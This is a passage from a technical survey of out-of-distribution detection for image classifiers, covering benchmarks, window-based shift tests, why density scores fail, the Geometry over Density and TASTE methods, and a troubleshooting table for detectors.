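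The hardest ImageNet test so far uses 655 OOD images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found in the validation set. Since these images went through the same collection process as the ID data, a detector can't succeed by recognising a different source or style of photograph. More than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or species. With a ResNet-50, the best of 21 detectors accepted 80.2% of the images as ID. The lowest acceptance rate with any of eight supervised backbones was 64.4%, from the relative Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features of DINOv3-7B. A Mahalanobis score led on six of the eight backbones. Simple Gaussian scores on well-prepared features are still competitive in 2026, but fine-grained near-OOD detection remains poor with all of these methods.

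Evaluations on data other than everyday photographs show larger differences between logit and feature scores. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on images of apple leaves labeled as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The AUROC for three OOD datasets is as follows.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
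| Logit energy | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Logit energy after fine-tuning with outliers | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |

Without fine-tuning on outliers, the logit energy was worse than chance on flowers and hardly better than chance on cars. Shah describes it as a meaningful improvement over softmax confidence, which these numbers don't support. The features contained more information than the logits. The distance to the five nearest training features, also without this fine-tuning, reached an AUROC of about 81% on flowers. For the same comparison, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 58% in the text but 41.5% in the table. Reversing the table's ranking would give 58.5%, so one of the two calculations may have the wrong sign.

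Fine-tuning used 1,600 outlier images and changed the classifier, so it isn't a post-hoc method. Shah tested neither a Gaussian mixture nor a learned density, and HEAT's value on such data is unknown. A composition that gives the logit energy equal weight might do worse here than the feature scores alone. That would be consistent with the medical image benchmarks in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), where feature-based scores clearly beat both logit-based and hybrid scores on average.

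We can't compare HEAT's 2023 figures directly with current OpenOOD results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* lists a near-OOD AUROC of 80.9% for the plain logit energy with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. On the same pair of near-OOD datasets, Lafon and colleagues' results average 76.7% for the logit energy and 77.7% for full HEAT. The change of classifier and test setup raises the logit energy's score by 4.2 points, while HEAT improved on it by only 1.0, so a fair comparison has to run HEAT and the newer detectors on the same network.

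### Testing a window of inputs for shift

A user may also want to know whether a whole stream of inputs has changed, for example after someone replaces a camera. Dadalto and colleagues compare the scores in a window of recent inputs with the scores of a fixed reference window of ID inputs. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

KS = the maximum over δ of |F_window(δ) − F_reference(δ)|,

where F(δ) is the share of scores at or below δ. Take the ten energies from section 1, with the ID energies 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3 and 4.0 as the reference and 2.1, 3.2, 3.8, 4.6 and 5.5 as the window. At δ = 2.3, F is 0.8 for the reference and 0.2 for the window. No other value of δ gives a larger gap, so KS is 0.6. Two samples of five from the same distribution would differ this much 36% of the time, so this window is too small to show a shift.

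For larger windows, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate signals a shift when KS exceeds about

1.36 · √(1/r + 1/m),

where r is the size of the reference window and m the size of the test window. A large KS is evidence of a shift. The rule that Dadalto and colleagues print has the inequality the other way round, which is presumably a slip.

The test's sensitivity depends on the detector. At its usual threshold, a detector with an FPR95 of 23.5% accepts 95% of ID inputs and 23.5% of OOD inputs, a gap of 0.715. If a share w of the window is OOD, the expected gap at that threshold is 0.715w. The last column gives the w at which this gap reaches the cut-off, where the test has at least a roughly even chance of detecting the shift.

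| Window size (reference of 1,000) | KS cut-off | Share of OOD inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.175 | 24% |
| 200 | 0.105 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 8.5% |

In the base-rate example, where 1% of inputs are OOD, the expected gap can't exceed 0.01. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 37,000 inputs per window, even though the same detector flags 76 of every 100 OOD inputs individually. Window tests suit changes that affect many inputs at once, not rare OOD inputs.

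Dadalto and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a reference window of 1,000 inputs. With eight inputs per window, their Fisher combination of 14 scores perfectly separated fully OOD windows from ID windows. With three, its AUROC on OpenImage-O was 95.7%, compared with 93.0% for single images. The logit energy gained more, rising from 88.7% to 93.4%, but GradNorm fell from 84.4% to 67.4%.

In a separate experiment, they moved a window of 64 inputs along a stream one input at a time, while corruptions such as noise and pixelation grew stronger. They tracked the average score in the window instead of KS. With a ResNet-50, its correlation with the classifier's accuracy in the same window averaged 0.96 for both softmax confidence and Fisher's method, and 0.81 for the Mahalanobis score. A score that tracks accuracy is useful because accuracy can't be measured without labels. But the corruption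 only increased, so any score that rises steadily with it would correlate strongly with accuracy. A stream in which conditions worsen and then recover would be a harder test.

False alarms accumulate when the test is repeated. A stream of 10,000 ID inputs contains 156 separate windows of 64, and a 5% test would flag about eight of them. Reducing this to one false alarm in every twenty such streams would require raising the KS cut-off from 0.175 to about 0.27. Sliding windows share most of their inputs, so their false alarms come in clusters and the formula no longer gives the rate for the whole stream. A safer method is to run the complete monitoring procedure on a long stream of held-out ID inputs and raise the cut-off until false alarms are rare enough. The stream should contain the normal variation in classes and conditions, because KS also responds to harmless changes, such as a day with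 more trucks than usual.

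## Failures of density scores and how to diagnose them

A density-based detector can miss OOD inputs for three reasons. The density estimate may be inaccurate, the backbone may have discarded whatever distinguishes the OOD inputs, or the density may be exact but high for inputs the user wants to flag. A better density model helps only when the estimate is inaccurate, so it is worth finding the cause before training one.

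### Inaccurate estimates

Running several estimators on the same features shows whether a poor result comes from the estimator or the features. Järve and colleagues compared their diffusion model with simpler densities, including a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of density on each training feature. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, near-OOD AUROC was 59.6% for the kernel estimate, 62.9% for a Gaussian mixture, 69.2% for a single Gaussian and 87.3% for the diffusion model. Nearest neighbours reached 90.6% on the same features, so the weak results come from the estimators. Lafon and colleagues' Gaussian mixture reached about 89% on the same near-OOD datasets with another network, which suggests that results from two Gaussian mixtures can differ widely.

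Comparing energies across ID data can reveal overfitting without any OOD examples. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion model gave test images visibly different likelihoods from training images, and Järve and colleagues suspect overfitting. However, the classifier was also trained on these training images, so their features may differ from those of new images even if the density model did not overfit. To separate the two effects, one can hold out a tenth of the training images when fitting the density. An energy gap between the images used for fitting and the held-out images points to an overfitted density, while a gap between the held-out images and new ID images points to the classifier as the cause.

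False-alarm rates for each class are also worth checking, because an energy-based model whose chains don't mix (section 3) can assign energies that are too high to a whole class.

### Feature collapse

If an OOD input and an ID input have the same feature vector, every score computed from that vector is the same for both. Training a classifier can cause this, because discarding differences that don't help distinguish the ID classes doesn't increase the training loss. Van Amersfoort and colleagues discussed this problem, called feature collapse, in 2021.

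*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When dogs were the OOD data, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%. In a plot of the features' two main directions of variation, dogs almost entirely overlap with cats. This suggests that the features don't separate the two animals, but they could still differ in other directions.

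A more direct test is to train a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features and measure its AUROC on held-out ones. The paper calls this classifier an oracle because no post-hoc detector has access to OOD labels. On ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD dataset, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below 100%, even with features from the largest DINOv2 network. The paper treats this gap as unavoidable error for any feature-based detector.

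A linear oracle can fail even when the features contain the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs. For example, if OOD features surround the ID features, a linear classifier scores about 50%, while a Gaussian can separate the two groups perfectly. A nonlinear classifier should also fail before we conclude that the information is missing.

Without OOD labels, one can still compare backbones, but the evidence is weaker. Ding and colleagues' diffusion model did far worse on MAE features than on DINOv2 features (section 1). Nearest neighbours and ViM's residual score showed the same pattern, averaging 66.6% and 65.5% on MAE but 93.1% and 92.2% on DINOv2. Three such different estimators are unlikely to fail together by chance, so the MAE features are probably the cause. But the comparison can't show whether MAE discarded the relevant information or only made it hard to detect with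 these scores.

The simplest remedy for collapse is to use another backbone or an earlier layer. Some researchers instead train the network with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs. In networks with residual connections, it can also help keep different inputs apart. Järve and colleagues point out that when this training improves a detector, the gain may come from better features rather than the density model. Spectral normalisation also requires retraining the classifier, so the detector is no longer post-hoc.

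### Differences hidden among other directions

An exact density can detect a shift poorly even when the features contain enough information to detect it well. In section 2's example, the features are 512-dimensional Gaussians and the shift is four standard deviations in one direction. A linear oracle reaches an AUROC of 99.8%, while the exact ID density reaches about 64%. Keeping 32 directions, including the shifted one, raises the density's AUROC to about 88%.

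*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a similar effect on real features. For each OOD dataset, it computed the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, then kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the best Mahalanobis score. This improved AUROC by an average of more than ten points across four ImageNet networks. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

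A user without OOD data can't find these directions. On one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to reduce the weight of irrelevant directions using ID data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved detection with ResNets, but with transformers they made little difference or worsened it.

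### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a more general objection to density scores in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an invertible change of coordinates should not affect whether an input counts as an outlier, because it keeps all the information about the input.

Density scores violate this principle. By the change-of-variables formula (section 5), an invertible map F with matrix of derivatives J(z) changes the density to

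p_new(F(z)) = p(z) / |det J(z)|.

The density falls where F stretches the space and rises where F compresses it. Suppose z follows a standard normal distribution and F is its cumulative distribution function, so F(z) is the probability of a value at or below z. The derivative of F is p(z), so the new density is p(z)/p(z) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1 and can no longer be used to rank points. In several dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh transform one coordinate at a time, using its cumulative distribution function conditional on the earlier coordinates.

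They also show that a suitable map can produce any ranking. For example, a map with derivative p(z)² changes the density from p(z) to 1/p(z), which reverses the ranking.

| Coordinates | Density at z = 0 | Density at z = 3 | More unusual point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.399 | 0.0044 | z = 3 |
| Map with derivative p(z) | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Map with derivative p(z)² | 2.5 | 226 | z = 0 |

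Rotating the features or rescaling individual coordinates doesn't change how an exact density ranks inputs, because a linear map has the same determinant everywhere. The ratio of OOD density to ID density is the same in any coordinates, because both densities change by the same factor. However, a post-hoc detector can estimate only the ID density.

### Typicality

In high dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can be unlike any sample from it. A standard normal distribution in 512 dimensions is densest at the origin, where the energy ½‖z‖² is zero. Samples from this distribution have an average energy of 256 with a standard deviation of 16, so the origin is 16 standard deviations below the average. A density detector would still rate the origin as the most normal point. Similarly, the single-colour images in section 2 had short feature vectors and got low Mahalanobis scores.

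A typicality test flags inputs whose energy is unusually high or unusually low. It accepts z if

|E(z) − Ē| ≤ ε,

where Ē is the average energy on ID data and ε is a threshold. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed this approach in 2019 for groups of inputs, averaging the energy over the group. Using it on single inputs has a cost, because false alarms now come from both ends. If the energies are normally distributed and each end gets half of a 5% false-alarm rate, the upper threshold rises from 1.64 to 1.96 standard deviations, so the detector misses more ordinary OOD inputs. When length is the problem, scaling features to unit length is a better first remedy.

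Typicality tests also depend on the choice of coordinates. In Le Lan and Dinh's uniform coordinates, every point has the average energy, so the test accepts everything. An ordinary density score can also change when the same 512-dimensional Gaussian samples are described by their length and direction. The density of the length r is proportional to r⁵¹¹ exp(−r²/2), which is zero at the origin and highest near r = 22.6, so the score would now flag the origin, where the density was highest before.

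### Are features a reasonable coordinate system?

One reply is that users don't choose coordinates arbitrarily. A good backbone places images with similar content close together, and the user can fix this space before seeing any OOD data. Järve and colleagues proved that density is then optimal if OOD inputs are evenly spread in that space (section 5). This is compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's conclusion, since they ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

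If the assumption holds, more accurate densities should generally detect OOD inputs better. Ding and colleagues' diffusion models on DINOv2 features followed this pattern, but Cook and colleagues' flows did not. The clearest evidence against the assumption comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, which fitted a Gaussian mixture to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features and then moved the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix. The fit to ID data got worse at each step, while OOD detection improved.

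Replacing the covariance matrix with the identity matrix turns the Mahalanobis distance into the ordinary distance to a class mean, which gives less weight to directions where ID features vary little. Evenly spread OOD inputs would stand out most in those directions, so the result suggests that the OOD inputs were not evenly spread, although irregular feature lengths may also have contributed. A fixed feature space is a defensible choice of coordinates, but users need to test whether low density in it corresponds to the inputs that matter.

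### Do classifier features suit OOD detection at all?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the whole approach is misdirected because neither feature scores nor logit scores measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature score measures the input's distance from the training features, and a logit score measures the classifier's uncertainty about the label.

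The paper's experiments show that a classifier's uncertainty about the label can be a poor guide to whether an input is OOD. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the classifier is unsure about their label even though they are ID. Logit scores had an AUROC of about 60% at separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, and they were close to chance on the striped images in Textures. The paper also tested BART, a text model trained on MultiNLI to judge how one sentence relates to another. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID examples, uncertainty scores also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI.

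Some of these results are less damaging than they look. SNLI uses the same task and labels as MultiNLI, so a user might want the model to accept SNLI examples. Comparing a post-hoc detector to the oracle is also unfair because the oracle has access to the OOD data.

The paper recommends estimating the probability that an input comes from another distribution, but this requires some knowledge of that distribution, as its one-dimensional example illustrates. The ID and OOD data come from normal distributions with variance 1, centred at 0 and 2 respectively. The exact ID density has an AUROC of 85.5%, while a badly wrong density, centred far to the left, ranks points from left to right and reaches 92.1%. If the OOD data are centred at −2 instead, the wrong density's AUROC falls to 7.9%, while the exact density's stays at 85.5%.

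Another experiment in the paper has the same problem. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines had an extra "OOD" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but was bad at recognising hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more. Järve and colleagues also cite a 2022 theorem by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn perfect OOD detection for every possible case from ID data alone.

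The paper gives good reasons not to expect guarantees from classifier features, but these features can still be useful, since many of the detectors in earlier sections separate far-OOD inputs well. The objection is strongest for near-OOD inputs, where training is least likely to make the features capture the relevant differences.

### Geometry over Density and TASTE

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid using density alone as the score. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses one diffusion model, trained on 32 × 32 photographs of faces, to detect OOD inputs for other datasets too. The method adds noise to an image at each of ten levels and records the model's noise predictions. It reduces these predictions to two numbers, the sum of their squares and the sum of their squared changes between neighbouring noise levels. The OOD score is a soft minimum of the distances from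 this pair to the pairs from 80 to 150 ID images.

The method averaged an AUROC of 93.7% over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 93.1% for DiffPath, an earlier method that also uses a single diffusion model. It beat likelihood by much more, but each of the paper's tables uses baselines trained on one dataset, even where a different dataset is in-distribution (ID). Training the likelihood baseline on the ID data raises its average from about 60% to 71%. With SVHN as the ID data, the retrained baseline reaches 99.0%, ahead of the new method's 97.9%.

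The paper's central claim is that geometry works better than density. In a comparison on the same diffusion model, its soft minimum scored 86.9% and a Gaussian mixture scored 83.9%. But the soft minimum used two numbers per image and the mixture used six, and in another test, using only those two scored 3.4 points higher than using all six. With six numbers each, the Mahalanobis distance scored 84.5% and nearest neighbours 83.7%, both close to the mixture. These two methods are also closely related to density estimates (sections 2 and 5). The score for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is only 54.7% in the main table but 77.4% elsewhere in the text.

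Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, ask whether a shift affects the classifier. Their score combines the slope of the log density with the slope of one classifier output f:

r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x),

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives. Multiplying r by p gives the divergence of p∇f, which integrates to zero if p fades out far from the data. The average of r on ID data is therefore zero.

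Suppose p is a standard normal distribution in two dimensions and the task is to compute x₂ − x₁. Then r = x₁ − x₂. Moving the data ten units along (1, 1) leaves the average of r at zero, while moving them ten units along (1, −1) raises it to 14.1. The average log density falls by 50 in both cases, although only the second move changes x₂ − x₁. Kozyra and Reinert found the same pattern with a small trained network. On handwritten digits, their score stayed near zero when they moved the digits, which didn't affect accuracy, and rose when they rotated the digits, which did affect accuracy.

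The next table gives AUROC on five standard OOD datasets and on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool the classifier.

| Score | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit energy | 85.2 | 35.5 | 89.7 | 22.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.9 | 58.2 | 92.6 | 67.9 |
| ViM | 81.7 | 55.0 | 94.3 | 37.6 |
| TASTE | 76.5 | 61.4 | 84.9 | 77.4 |

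TASTE is strongest on adversarial images and weakest on the standard datasets, although it had the lowest FPR95 on the standard CIFAR-10 tests. The ImageNet version omits Δf, which takes too much compute, and sums responses over many classes. Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that they have no simple test of whether the density slope is accurate enough. Judging by its formula, TASTE may also miss an OOD input if the classifier is so confident that f is nearly flat around it, because both terms are then close to zero. TASTE is therefore better suited to monitoring harmful shifts than to replacing a density score for new classes.

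### Finding the cause

Composition adds another way to fail, because a weak term can make the score worse than its best term. Suppose two standardised energies are independent, and OOD inputs raise one by two standard deviations but leave the other unchanged. The useful energy alone has an AUROC of 92%, but the mean of both has only 84%. If OOD inputs raise the better energy by a and the other by b, and the spread and correlation ρ are the same on ID and OOD data, the mean beats the better energy only when

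b > a (√(2(1 + ρ)) − 1).

Adding a weaker energy to a better one improves detection only if the weaker one responds to the shift at least 41% as strongly when the two are independent, or 73% as strongly when their correlation is 0.5. This may explain why adding the logit energy to the average-pooled mixture raised FPR95 on CIFAR-100 (section 6).

Several checks in the table below need OOD examples. If these influence the choice of remedy, the final test should use different OOD datasets.

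| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that separates the causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ID inputs have higher energies than training inputs | Overfitted density, or a classifier that has fitted its training images | Leave a tenth of the training images out of the density fit and compare the three groups | Simpler density or larger penalty if the density overfits; otherwise standardise on held-out data |
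| A learned density does worse than a Gaussian or nearest neighbours | Poor estimation | Repeat with other seeds on the same features; run longer chains for an energy-based model | Use the simpler score or improve the training |
| One class causes most false alarms | Chains that don't mix, or a shared covariance that doesn't fit the class | See whether the uncorrected mixture has the same problem | Start chains from the mixture; if the mixture is at fault, scale features to unit length |
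| All estimators do badly, and so does a nonlinear oracle | Feature collapse | Train the same oracle on another backbone or layer | Change the backbone or layer |
| All estimators do badly, but an oracle does well | The difference lies in a few directions | Score again using only the main directions of the ID and OOD features together | Try adding a logit score; select directions only if the type of OOD input is known |
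| OOD inputs have lower energies than most ID inputs | Short feature vectors, or dense regions without typical samples | Plot energy against feature length | Scale to unit length; if the problem remains, use a two-sided threshold |
| Logit energy works on one classifier but not on an equally accurate one | Classification doesn't determine the logit energy (section 2) | Compare a feature score on both classifiers | Rely on the feature score |
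| A composed score is worse than its best term | A weak term, overlapping errors or mismatched scales | Remove one term at a time; compare correlations and histograms on held-out ID data | Drop the weak or overlapping term; use ranks if the histograms differ in shape |
| Many alarms, but the classifier remains accurate | A harmless shift | Label a sample of flagged inputs and measure accuracy | Add such inputs to the ID data, or use a task-aware score |
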